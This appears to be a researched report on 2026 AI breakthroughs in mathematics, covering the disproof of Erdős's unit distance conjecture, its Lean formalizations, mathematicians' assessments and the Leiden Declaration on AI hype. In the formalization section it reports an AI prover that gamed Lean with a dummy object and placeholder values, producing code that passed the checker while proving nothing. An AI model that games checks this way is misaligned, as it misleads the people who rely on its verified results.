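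"Solved" also needs a qualification, because the model settled Erdős's conjecture but did not determine how fast the largest number of unit distances grows. Bloom says settling the conjecture was enough to meet the terms of Erdős's $500 prize.

The case for "autonomously" is good if the word refers to the mathematics. The prompt contains no hint, and the verbatim answer contains the full argument. People trained the model, chose the collection of problems, set up the grading, and later checked and rewrote the proof, but none of this supplied a mathematical idea. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can compare the prompt with the answer, but they can't rerun the model or see the company's other attempts. Any failed attempts would bear on how reliable the model is, but they wouldn't make this attempt less autonomous.

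### Formalizing the disproof

The first Lean version of the proof appeared eight days after the announcement. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), dated 28 May, describes how the company's AI system turned the proof into 33,087 lines of code. The system at first assumed about 30 outside results, then reduced that number to two. The remaining two are the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations, which together make the tower of fields infinite, though Buzzard speaks of one profound theorem.

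After the system's first attempt, Buzzard found errors that Lean could not have caught, in the statements of the assumed theorems. A second attempt corrected them. Logical Intelligence then rechecked the whole proof with a tool that uses two independent Lean kernels, the small programs that verify each logical step.

Two other groups ran into the same gap in Lean's mathematical library in June. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also assumed the two theorems, checked their statements by hand and needed less than half as much code. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a failed attempt in which the AI was not allowed to assume missing theorems. The AI instead invented a dummy object, called it a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code, although it proved nothing about actual number fields. The run then stalled because the geometric steps needed properties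 the dummy object lacked.

Boris Alexeev's version of 26 June closed the gap. He guided Sol, a new OpenAI model, for three weeks while it wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean. Buzzard notes that Lean's mathematical library has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write. The missing number theory takes more than 100 pages on paper, and in 2025 Buzzard thought formalizing all of it was a fantasy.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Lines of Lean | Theorems assumed |
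|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Intelligence | 28 May | 33,087 | 2 |
| Soltani Moakhar and colleagues | June | 14,831 | 2 |
| Alexeev, with Sol | 26 June | 1.2 million | None |

The complete proof also answered a public challenge. Kim Morrison had posted the theorem, with its fixed exponent above 1, on Lean's website as a problem for AI systems. Morrison's page still listed it as "Not yet solved" on 12 June. The code in plby's *Erdos90*, which appears to be Alexeev's, includes the model's original proof and the version submitted to the challenge.

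Alpöge's weaker theorem took far less effort to formalize. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalized it in one working day on 11 June, according to the notes to *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*.

### Anthropic's reproduction

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, employees of its rival Anthropic said their model Claude Mythos could also solve the problem. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* quotes the engineer Sholto Douglas, who described a "cute, simple proof". Anthropic had built its test system after the solution of problem 1196. In this system, several isolated copies of the model work on a problem, one copy summarizes their ideas, and further copies receive the summary and continue independently. OpenAI had said its own model worked without any such scaffolding.

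Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, and Litt called the result "a bit worse". The construction that Tao later attributed to Mythos, which may be the same simple proof, refutes only the sharp form of the conjecture in OpenAI's prompt, because its exponent still tends to 1. But according to The Decoder, Mythos reportedly also found OpenAI's stronger solution.

The reproduction makes it less likely that OpenAI's result depended on one exceptional model or one lucky run. It is weaker evidence than a success before 20 May would have been, because Anthropic's staff already knew that the conjecture was false and that the problem was worth another try. For people, deciding to look for a counterexample had been one of the main obstacles.

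## What did mathematicians conclude about AI from the two results?

The mathematicians who examined the two proofs agreed that AI had done something valuable, and most expected more to come. They disagreed about why it had succeeded. Some saw the kind of originality they admire in people. Others thought AI had an advantage on problems that require wide knowledge and patience but no deep new idea.

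Most of these opinions come from the individual comments in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues. None of the nine authors listed OpenAI as an employer, but according to Quanta Magazine, Jacob Tsimerman announced in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, that he was leaving academia to work there.

### The case for original ability

Arul Shankar made the strongest claim, writing that current models do more than help mathematicians and "are capable of having original ingenious ideas", which they can then carry through. He based this on the chain of thought as well as the proof. The model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample and moved quickly through ideas from many areas, but worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. Its chain of thought included the possibility that the best arrangements of points might involve algebraic numbers of enormous degree,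 and that this could be a source of counterexamples and not just an annoyance, followed by the conclusion that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

However, the published chain of thought is an edited version, and editing can make a search look more purposeful than it was. The proof is better evidence for Shankar's view. Erdős had kept one number field and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and changed the field. This idea was new to this problem, though not to mathematics. Shankar points out that some number theorists do this routinely, for example when they fix a prime and count the fields in which it splits completely. But they usually compare fields of the same degree, and letting the degree grow without limit is much less common, especially for a question about the plane.

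Noga Alon called the disproof an outstanding achievement because the AI did what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". This comparison is weaker than it sounds. Most of those researchers were probably trying to prove the conjecture, which nobody could have done because it is false. Only the few who looked for a counterexample were attempting what the model did.

Timothy Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". In his view, no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that excited him in itself and not just as a sign of things to come. He had been less enthusiastic about problem 1196, which he described to Castelvecchi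 as "reasonably interesting".

A journal editor cares much more about whether a theorem is correct, new and important than about how its author found it. A paper can therefore deserve a place in the *Annals* even if its author succeeded mainly through persistence. In *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, Devlin says he thinks the AI succeeded because it assumed that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one worked. He adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. So persistence with known methods doesn't rule out originality, unless mathematicians hold AI to a stricter standard than students.

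### Why people had missed the answers

Thomas Bloom was very surprised by the news, but a little less so when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and even less when he saw that it generalized Erdős's grid. He listed four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find it. The right-hand column below draws on the nine authors' comments.

| Condition | How often people met it |
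|---|---|
| Spend a lot of time on the problem | Often in discrete geometry, but Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, both number theorists, had never heard of it |
| Seriously try to disprove the conjecture | Rarely; Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but never about disproving it |
| Believe that other number fields were worth exploring | Rarely; any single field just gives Erdős's bound again |
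| Know enough class field theory to see that existing results supply the towers | Often among algebraic number theorists |

The first and last conditions rarely occur together, because people who know a lot about class field theory tend to work on other problems. This leads Litt to suspect that incentives to specialize "have cost us some high-quality science".

According to Bloom, the model met all four conditions by being very patient and knowing a vast range of techniques. It met the first one only because OpenAI had put the problem in its test collection. Litt sees this as a general difference between people and AI. A mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of the problems. Trawling gives neglected ideas a chance, but the problems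 the AI solves are the ones that happened to suit it.

In his own brief attempt, Tsimerman thought of letting the degree grow, but he writes that it is hard to think through the construction's many choices without losing one's guiding intuition. He suggests that AI systems may have an edge in such patient work because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed, though he adds that this is not yet robustly true. He also warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

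Specialists had studied problem 1196 for years, so lack of attention is a poor explanation for why it remained unsolved. Terence Tao told Scientific American that they had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Everyone began with the same standard sequence of moves, and he thought a kind of mental block had made the problem look harder than it was. Jared Duker Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

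Mathematicians found it harder to agree on what the wrong turn had been. According to some commenters, whose account Castelvecchi reports, people had begun by translating the problem into probability theory, while GPT kept to its original language. On Bloom's forum, one participant blamed a move from whole numbers to continuous quantities. Another objected that Erdős's original argument and Lichtman's both use whole numbers throughout. The first participant then gave a narrower explanation, which fits the mathematics best: the older arguments had used too little information about a number's prime factors. Experts debated this even after seeing the solution, so the wrong turn can't have been easy to spot beforehand.

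Patience and wide knowledge explain how a model finds a good idea, but not how it recognizes one. In the forum comment where he raised survivor bias, Tao asked why the model had kept the von Mangoldt idea after dropping so many others. He tentatively suggested that these models were still weak at developing a strategy. Arb Research's reruns suggest that GPT-5.4 Pro could usually stick with a workable idea on this problem, but they don't show how.

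### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, tried to define more exactly what makes a proof hard. He and three colleagues had discussed a measure they informally call "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In their measure, the difficulty of a proof is roughly the length of the shortest set of hints from which experts could rebuild it.

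Gowers suggests a measure like 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time an expert needs to rebuild the proof from them. Length alone isn't enough, because an expert could guess a short hint by trying all 2^k possibilities. There are 1,024 possibilities for a 10-bit hint and about a trillion for a 40-bit hint. Gowers imagines a standard "hint book" in which the most useful pieces of advice have the shortest codes.

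He then applied this to the unit distance proof. The first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That takes one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers counts it as more because it would have surprised most experts. In information theory, learning something to which you had given probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits. An expert who thought the conjecture had a 1 in 16 chance of being false would get 4 bits from this hint. (The 1 in 16 is only an illustration.)

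Next, the expert needs a general hint to build on Erdős's grid, and doing so leads naturally to other number fields. Gowers asked Will Sawin what would have helped after that. Sawin suggested trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded in size. He thought this would have led to substantial progress but probably would not have reduced the rest to an exercise.

Gowers concluded that the hints were fairly short in total, even allowing for surprise, because much of the remaining material was already in the literature. He suspected that Guth and Katz's proof on distinct distances would have needed many more hints, since it used several ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He admitted he was "speculating wildly".

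The measure is useful for stating the disagreement, but nobody has calculated it for either proof, and people who already know a proof may underestimate how many hints it takes to find it. Tsimerman had in effect found the first two hints and thought of half of the third, yet he made no progress. Perhaps he needed more time (t in the measure), or perhaps finding the proof takes more hints than Gowers thought. The measure also depends on who the experts are, since a geometer who knew no class field theory would need a much longer set of hints.

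### Relief that it was a disproof

Gowers spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture, and wondered whether "it would be all over for mathematicians very soon". He was very relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He did not claim that the model had found its counterexample this way.

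Price's solution of problem 1196 is a proof, which is a reason not to make too much of this distinction. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, sorts AI's advances in mathematics into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The unit distance result is both. The solution of problem 1196 belongs only to the second group, since it uses the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool that nobody had thought to use there. The second group therefore describes the two results better than the first.

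Despite his relief, Gowers expected rapid progress. He thought people might keep an advantage on proofs that need many hints only if AI searched through possible hints much less efficiently than they do. He saw no obvious sign of that in the chain of thought. Even if progress stalled, he thought people would find it hard to compete, because they also struggle with proofs that need many hints.

His formula also suggests that speed alone would not enable AI to find much harder proofs. Because the number of possible hints doubles with each bit, a system that tries 1,000 times as many hints gains only about 10 bits. To find much harder proofs, it would have to get better at judging which ideas are worth trying.

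### Could people have found the counterexample?

Wood believed that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample if they had been asked to look for one a month earlier and had spent as much time on it as the authors later spent on the AI's solution. But she added that without the AI's proof, nobody had a particular reason to look for a counterexample, assemble such a group or join one.

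The first half of her argument is plausible but impossible to test. Sawin simplified the construction soon after reading it and then found a much better exponent, so the group certainly had the necessary skill. But improving a proof is easier than finding one. Her imagined group would also have known to look for a counterexample, and that knowledge was one of the main things people had lacked.

The second half makes the AI's contribution look larger. Choosing a promising problem and the right tools is part of research, and by her account nobody was likely to apply these tools to this problem. She concluded that mathematicians should think about how AI can help them find more ways to use ideas from one field in another.

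### Failures, citations and unpaid work

Wood also warned that people can easily draw the wrong conclusions from a success if they don't see the failures. In Google DeepMind's trial on Erdős problems, for instance, most of the solutions that passed the system's own check were wrong. Wood expected that it would often be easier for AI to convince people it had a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thought mathematicians were not ready for this.

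By August, Bloom had described much the same problem to Quanta Magazine. People without the background to check a proof were posting 100- to 200-page papers that AI had written and checked. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. The two results don't have this problem, because experts read both proofs and Lean has confirmed both theorems.

Wood's point about citations is harder to resolve. When a person doesn't cite closely related work, colleagues assume that they didn't know about it and had the ideas independently. Colleagues can't assume this about a model, which is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work". But a missing citation doesn't prove that the model copied, since no one can easily trace which papers influenced a given step. Wood expected people to write many papers containing ideas that AI had suggested, and wanted mathematicians to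 agree on how to cite in such cases.

Victor Wang asked who should benefit when AI builds on mathematicians' work. The chain of thought suggests that the model used Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work on towers of number fields. Wang wondered whether they had expected an AI to turn their papers into "headline results" with large financial implications, and whether mathematicians who post papers online for free want them to be available to AI too. Mathematicians have always built on each other's work without paying for it, and the usual reward is a citation. Now a company may profit from that work through a model that the original researchers could not use. Wang proposed no rule, but he thought this "implicit social contract" needed more attention.

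Tao also warned in September that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers may then have reason to stop sharing promising directions before publication, which Tao said would do "serious long-term damage" to the field.

### What mathematicians learned from the proofs

Bloom asks whether any given AI proof has taught people something new about the problem. His answer for the unit distance result was "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory had far more to contribute to such questions than mathematicians had suspected, though it brought no new geometric tools. He predicted that many algebraic number theorists would look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry in the coming months.

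The idea did spread quickly, with Bloom's help. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used fields whose degree grows roughly like the logarithm of the size of the set. Their result also shows that the methods behind most proofs in that area cannot prove the conjecture for whole numbers, where it remains open. Those methods use only geometry and combinatorics, so they apply to every finite set of real numbers, including the sets for which the conjecture is false. A proof for whole numbers would have to use some property special to them.

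In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that sets of this kind cannot be counterexamples if they all come from one fixed number field. So the degree of the number fields must grow here too, which was part of the hint Sawin suggested.

Tao and Lichtman were hopeful about the method from problem 1196, but Tao was more cautious. "We have discovered a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy," he said in April, using "anatomy" to mean how numbers break up into primes. He added that the method's long-term significance was not yet clear. Lichtman had felt since graduate school that the problems about primitive sets were connected, and he said the method confirmed this. The paper by Alexeev and colleagues soon provided good evidence for his view by proving a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture,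 which specialists had long regarded as a "master theorem" for the area.

The method's value outside primitive sets is less certain. When he announced the paper, Tao described an emerging "developmental anatomy of integers", which treats a large number as something that gains or loses prime factors over time. Its main example is the zeta process, a random number that changes as a parameter s falls towards 1. At each s, it equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s)n^s), and whenever it changes, the new value is a multiple of the old one. Forum participants used this process to sketch new proofs of weak forms of known theorems about prime factors. These proofs suggest the idea is useful more widely, but new theorems would be stronger evidence.

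### Which forecasts came true?

Litt suspected in May that mathematicians would soon find that more well-known problems have short, clever solutions. Such cases had been rare, and his examples were Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. He also expected AI to affect algebraic geometry soon, although its impact there had so far been minimal. AI's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomial maps, soon supported both forecasts. It doesn't show how AI will affect the long programmes of theory-building that occupy much of algebraic geometry.

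Alon predicted that AI would change mathematical research dramatically, and he has already stopped trying to solve Erdős problems. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine.

Gowers bet in May that progress was not about to plateau, and by August he had clearly won. OpenAI had just announced ten more results, including one on Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

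Gowers had also predicted that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that people could not explain away as easier than expected. His verdict on this in August was mixed. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) observes that experts were often amazed by AI solutions, then realized that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. Most of AI's best-known results were still examples or counterexamples, but he doubted that this explained what AI was good at, because looking for a suitable object is part of almost all mathematics, including the search for a proof. He thought it more likely that AI did best where one can try many ideas until one works, while people were still better at digging into a problem until they understood it.

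The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Gowers partly attributed this difference to published proofs leaving out the dead ends, which gives models little material for learning when to abandon an idea. His proposed test of whether AI had overcome this problem was a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns large sets with no three points in a line. He wrote that he expected AI's abilities to keep changing rapidly, and that his post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August 2026.

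## Did the two announcements prompt the Leiden Declaration?

The two results did not prompt the Declaration, because a group had agreed to write it in September 2025, almost seven months before Price gave problem 1196 to ChatGPT. They may have influenced its final wording, but this is hard to check because its authors do not seem to have published any dated drafts. They certainly influenced its reception. Many reporters described OpenAI's disproof before the Declaration, so readers could easily take the Declaration for a reply to OpenAI.

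### From a pub in Cambridge to a workshop in Leiden

In *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news magazine, Cursor, Jim Portegies says the idea for the declaration began in a pub. Portegies, a mathematician at the university, convened the authors. Ursula Martin of Oxford, Michael Harris of Columbia and Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden were at a conference in Cambridge. They decided to hold a workshop at the next conference they would all attend, in Leiden, and start drafting a document with other people there.

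The Leiden meeting, *Mechanization and Mathematical Research*, took place at the Lorentz Center from 15 to 19 September 2025. Around 60 people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and philosophers. The press release for the Declaration traces the idea to this workshop and does not mention the pub. Either origin dates the idea to long before April 2026, so the difference does not affect the question of causation.

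The best evidence is a report that was in print before either result existed. *Workshop "Mechanization and mathematical research"* (Breman, 2025), in the December issue of a Dutch mathematics journal, describes how participants formed a committee on the last day of the meeting to write "The Leiden Declaration of AI and Mathematics", with Portegies, Ochigame and Harris as coordinators. The project therefore had almost its final name eight months before the declaration was published.

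Two other pieces of evidence are consistent with this. On the day of the release, Harris recalled on his blog that he had first announced the drafting project there on 28 October 2025 (Silicon Reckoner, 2026). In February 2026 the Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop, interviewed Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of science, about it. In *Interview with Rodrigo Ochigame*, he listed the development of "a declaration of ethical principles" for AI in mathematics among the initiatives that had begun at the workshop.

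AI progress from before the two announcements prompted the Declaration. Breman writes, as background to the workshop, that machines could already solve most problems from international mathematical olympiads. When Kevin Buzzard described a future in which machines prove the Riemann hypothesis by themselves, journal editors in the room replied that they were already receiving a flood of papers written with language models, all claiming to prove it. Sloman likewise reports that the growing number of proofs written partly or entirely by AI was foremost in many attendees' minds. The two results of 2026 belong to the same trend, which is probably why it seems so natural to assume that they prompted the Declaration.

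The October 2025 episode, in which OpenAI staff credited GPT-5 with solutions it had only found in the literature, also came too late to have prompted the declaration. It happened a month after the workshop and eleven days before Harris announced the project. It would have been an obvious example for a warning about hype, but neither Harris nor Portegies mentions it in his account of the drafting.

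### Sixteen authors and eight months

Besides Portegies, Martin, Harris and Ochigame, the authors were Jarod Alper, Michael Barany, Alain Chavarri Villarello, Sander Dahmen, Walter Dean, Karthik Ganapathy, David Holmes, Mateja Jamnik, Steven Kelk, Bryna Kra, Bartosz Naskręcki and Johannes Schmitt. They came from fifteen universities. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* called them 16 mathematicians, but at least one of them, Ochigame, is not a mathematician. None of them was among the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper on the unit distance result.

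They worked for about eight months and, according to the Lorentz Center, received extensive feedback from the mathematical community. The work took a little longer than Harris had expected, because the group considered several options for how much the text should cover and its members had very different relationships to AI. Portegies saw his job as finding as much overlap as possible among their views. Ochigame told Sloman that he could not remember a writing process with "so much debate for such a short text". The final document is 11 pages long.

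### Could the results have changed the wording?

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* does not mention Price, OpenAI or any Erdős problem. This is weaker evidence against a link to the announcements than it looks, because a declaration meant to last would probably avoid naming particular companies and results even if it was written with them in mind.

The dates suggest that the announcements could have had some influence on the declaration. It describes practice "as of May 2026", so the authors were probably still revising it that month. Price's proof came seven weeks before the release and OpenAI's announcement thirteen days before. A group of sixteen that had argued over the text since the autumn is unlikely to have rewritten it in thirteen days, particularly as the International Mathematical Union also had to decide whether to endorse it, but adding or sharpening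 a sentence would have been much easier.

Distrust of the companies' motives predated both results. According to Breman, the workshop's closing recommendations included separating mathematicians' interests from corporate ones. Harris had argued in his talk that week that Silicon Valley makes its money from human experience. In the February interview, Ochigame said the workshop had taught him a lot about the commercial interests behind AI models for mathematics.

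None of this shows when the authors wrote the line "Don't believe the hype" or the advice to policymakers not to rely on press releases. Zenodo, a public repository for research documents, has only one version of the Declaration, dated 2 June. A March 2026 draft containing both passages would rule out the two results as an influence on them. Without such a draft, one can say that the authors already had reasons to write these passages before the results, and that nobody has shown the results were needed to prompt them.

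Harris denied a connection in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, a mid-June post on his blog, where he called the disproof and the Declaration "two independent events". He wrote that none of the authors knew in advance about OpenAI's announcement, and that they had been discussing when to release the Declaration for more than a month before they chose 2 June. The discussion must therefore have begun by early May, before OpenAI's post, though possibly after Price's proof. Harris doesn't say when they settled on 2 June, so the news of 20 May could have affected the choice. He is also an interested party, as he dislikes the suggestion that mathematicians acted out of fear. However, Breman's report confirms his account of the project's origin.

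### What the authors said about the results

The authors drew a connection in their press release, where Ochigame gives OpenAI's disproof as an example of the recent AI-assisted work that worries him deeply. The concerns he lists are closed access, poor attribution of related ideas, and secrecy about methods and resource use. The release names no other mathematical result and does not mention Price.

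The opening of the release also fits OpenAI's announcement well. The version that Harris posted on Silicon Reckoner begins with the question of what happens if a proof is the work of "a proprietary AI model that academic researchers cannot access". That describes OpenAI's internal model but not the public chatbot that Price used. Leiden University (2026) published a slightly adapted version that refers instead to "an algorithm that no one fully understands".

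So somebody wrote or revised the release after 20 May with the unit distance result in mind. At least one author therefore saw the result as an example of what the Declaration was about. But the result may not have changed the Declaration itself, since people often introduce a finished text with their most recent example.

Portegies was less specific when the Dutch newspaper NRC asked him about the Erdős problem. In Harris's translation on Silicon Reckoner, he said that solving a mathematics problem makes clever marketing, but that AI companies mainly want mathematics as training material, because a model that gets better at it also gets better at reasoning in general. Harris thought this answer should have ended the talk of cause and effect "once and for all". But Portegies was speaking about the companies' motives, not about when or why he and his colleagues wrote the Declaration, so his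 answer hardly settles the question. The December report is much better evidence for Harris's point.

Portegies told Cursor that it was "incredibly interesting" from a scientific perspective that AI could solve more and more problems. He thought AI was very good at applying ideas from one area of mathematics to another but had much more difficulty developing new theories. Several of the nine mathematicians had drawn a similar conclusion from the unit distance proof.

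Harris, one of the authors, complained to the news agency AFP about a promotional video OpenAI had posted a week before the release, not about a theorem. In the video, Terence Tao praised the potential of OpenAI's products to support research. Harris called Tao very generous but thought it was "not healthy" to keep turning to the same person as the voice of mathematics.

### How the press joined the events

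Physics World paired Price's proof with OpenAI's disproof on 29 May, before the Declaration came out. In June, Tangermann covered both results in the first two paragraphs of his Futurism article, then presented the Declaration as a "rebuke". He doesn't write that the results caused it, but "rebuke" suggests a response, and he doesn't mention the September workshop. A reader who knew only his article would naturally suppose that mathematicians had drafted the Declaration in response to the two results.

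Sloman's article gives the correct order of events, but not at the start. It begins with the shock over the unit distance result, moves on to mathematicians' fears about AI, and introduces the Declaration as an attempt "to address those fears". She lists its main proposals before explaining, after the second paragraph, that the authors had been working on it since the previous autumn.

In the headline of Hulick's 8 June article, the breakthrough "sparks" calls for guardrails. That is wrong as an account of how the Declaration began, but easier to defend if it refers to the wider debate, which grew after 20 May.

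AFP was more careful in connecting the two. Its report, published in The Star as *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, says the mathematicians' intervention "follows claims of increasing capability from AI firms", including performance in elite competitions and "alleged solutions" to open questions. It names neither result. Linking the Declaration to a long run of claims fits the drafting history much better than linking it to one announcement. However, "alleged" would be unfair to Price's proof and OpenAI's disproof, since both are correct.

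On 21 July, in an article about a later AI result, Fortune (2026) still listed the unit distance result in May and the Declaration in June as successive steps in AI's advance through mathematics.

By mid-June the authors had collected coverage in ten languages. Harris wrote that nearly every article mentioned OpenAI's result and that nearly all of those began with it. He has not published a count, and AFP's report is an exception, but the other examples mostly support his claim. He admitted that nobody can know how the press would have covered the Declaration without OpenAI's announcement. It might have attracted wide attention anyway, because it had the backing of the world body of mathematics and the release quoted several well-known mathematicians.

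Harris objected to the claim that the announcements prompted the Declaration because of the motive it implied. He noted that Science had called the Declaration a "public cry for help", and the Swedish newspaper Dagens ETC ran an article under a headline about mathematicians' AI panic. If mathematicians had signed because a machine had just beaten them at their own work, policymakers could dismiss their warning as self-interest. Harris said the emotions behind the text, at least for some of its authors, were outrage, disgust and indignation. He has a point about the dates, but his own group's press release had suggested the link he blames editors for making. The release also described the September workshop, so reporters could have got the order right.

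### Endorsement and signatures

The International Mathematical Union had endorsed the Declaration by the time it appeared. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the Union's Committee on Publishing, said in the press release that the committee was "deeply worried by the current situation". She thought that AI offered fantastic possibilities as an honest research assistant, but that this use was only a small part of what was going on. She told Sloman she was worried about the "huge mess" around the useful applications, which includes AI-written proofs reaching journals faster than editors can vet them.

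Individual support grew quickly in June.

| Date in 2026 | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June, at release | More than 130 | Gizmodo |
| 3 June | More than 150 | AFP, in The Star |
| Early June | More than 1,500 | Cursor |
| 11 June | More than 2,100 | Harris, in a Columbia University column |
| 19 June | 2,616 | The Declaration's website |
| 26 July | More than 3,000 | Gowers, on his blog |
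| Latest count, undated | 4,443 | The Declaration's website |

The figure of 150 mathematicians in many headlines was therefore out of date within days. The official list, *Signatories*, includes students, retired professors and people from neighbouring fields such as statistics, so not all 4,443 signatories are research mathematicians. Any individual who agrees with the text can sign. Institutions cannot sign, and the organizers show endorsements separately from the total, as *About this website* explains.

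The list includes Elon Lindenstrauss of the Institute for Advanced Study, a Fields medallist, who thanked the authors for a "thoughtful declaration". Harris's Columbia column, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), also names Peter Scholze and Tao as endorsers. Scholze generally avoids even reading AI-generated text. Tao, however, had co-written the paper that developed Price's proof and had just appeared in OpenAI's video, so his support is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Declaration was a protest against the two results.

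Timothy Gowers attended the September workshop but did not sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post from late July, he describes the declaration as one of the workshop's concrete outcomes and writes that his decision not to sign was not mainly because of any concrete disagreement with it.

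## What does the Declaration mean by hype, and do the announcements fit it?

The Leiden Declaration uses "hype" to mean publicity that exaggerates what AI products can do, and it says companies have a financial reason to produce it. It does not claim that AI's mathematical results are false. OpenAI's announcement of 20 May partly fits this description, most clearly where it moves from one theorem to claims about biology, engineering and AI research. Price's result hardly fits, although some of the press coverage does.

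### The two passages

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* uses the word "hype" only once, in the heading "Don't believe the hype", and never defines it. The heading appears in the recommendations for policymakers, with only two sentences under it. The Declaration urges caution because the technology industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. It then advises policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, "rather than relying on press releases or popular reporting of mathematical results".

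This is advice about whom to ask, and the experts' answers could lead a government to take AI more seriously. For example, a minister who had asked Timothy Gowers about the unit distance result in May would have heard that it was a milestone and that rapid progress was likely.

The other relevant passage is the fourth of the five threats the Declaration lists, which describes how publicity can distort the public's view of AI. Someone announces a result in a press release or blog post, often without a research paper or other information needed to evaluate it. The publicity comes "on market timelines", before mathematicians have had time to scrutinize the result. Reports then oversimplify, for example by exaggerating the importance of automated tools and undervaluing the human work that made those tools possible. The public may then take particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a commercial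 product's general reasoning ability, which the Declaration treats as misleading.

The Leiden Declaration treats wrong proofs separately from hype, as its first threat. *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (Roberts, 2026), a New York Times article, includes interviews with three of the Declaration's authors. One of them, Ursula Martin, also kept the two issues apart. She called the AI companies' achievements "absolutely extraordinary" and said the authors were not challenging them: "We're challenging the framing, we're challenging the behaviors around it."

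Michael Harris told the New York Times that corporations artificially generate much of the excitement, and that mathematicians should have the last word on what is mathematically exciting. By that standard, though, a good part of the excitement over the unit distance result was genuine, since it came from mathematicians such as Gowers and Daniel Litt, whom Understanding AI quotes.

In an AFP report published by The Star, Harris described "a competition to the death" in which the main AI laboratories use mathematics to attract investment. AFP added that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had just moved closer to stock market listings and that people believed OpenAI was not far behind. On Silicon Reckoner, Harris suggested that the Declaration might affect investors most, by giving them one more reason to be nervous.

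### Four questions to ask of an announcement

The fourth threat contains four separate complaints, which the table turns into questions.

| Question | OpenAI's announcement | Price's result |
|---|---|---|
| Did it lack a paper or the information needed to evaluate it? | No for the theorem, largely yes for the claims about the model | No |
| Did publicity come before mathematicians could scrutinize it? | Partly | Slightly, because of the press |
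| Did it overstate the tool or undervalue human work? | Mildly | Only in some press reports |
| Did it treat a mathematical task as a measure of general reasoning? | Yes, with some hedging | No |

### Could readers evaluate the results?

OpenAI published the proof and the companion paper with its post, so anyone with the right training could evaluate the theorem that day. One value the Declaration seeks to protect is that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument, and the proof meets this condition.

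OpenAI's claims about the model, such as that it had no special training in mathematics, are much harder to evaluate. Rodrigo Ochigame complained to Roberts that the company had released a "flashy promotional video" but nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources. This was partly wrong, since OpenAI's proof document describes the prompt and outlines the procedure. But he was right that outsiders could not find out what data the model was trained on or how much computing the proof took.

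Jim Portegies gave Sloman an older example of this kind of secrecy. In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its model AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods.

Readers could check more of Price's result, because they could see the original conversation and give the same problem to the same model. OpenAI kept the training data of GPT-5.4 Pro secret too, but nobody had to trust the company about Price's prompt or the model's output.

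### Did the publicity come too early?

Outside mathematicians checked OpenAI's proof before the announcement, but everyone else learned of the theorem and the experts' praise at the same time, from the company's website. The announcement does not mention submitting the proof to a journal.

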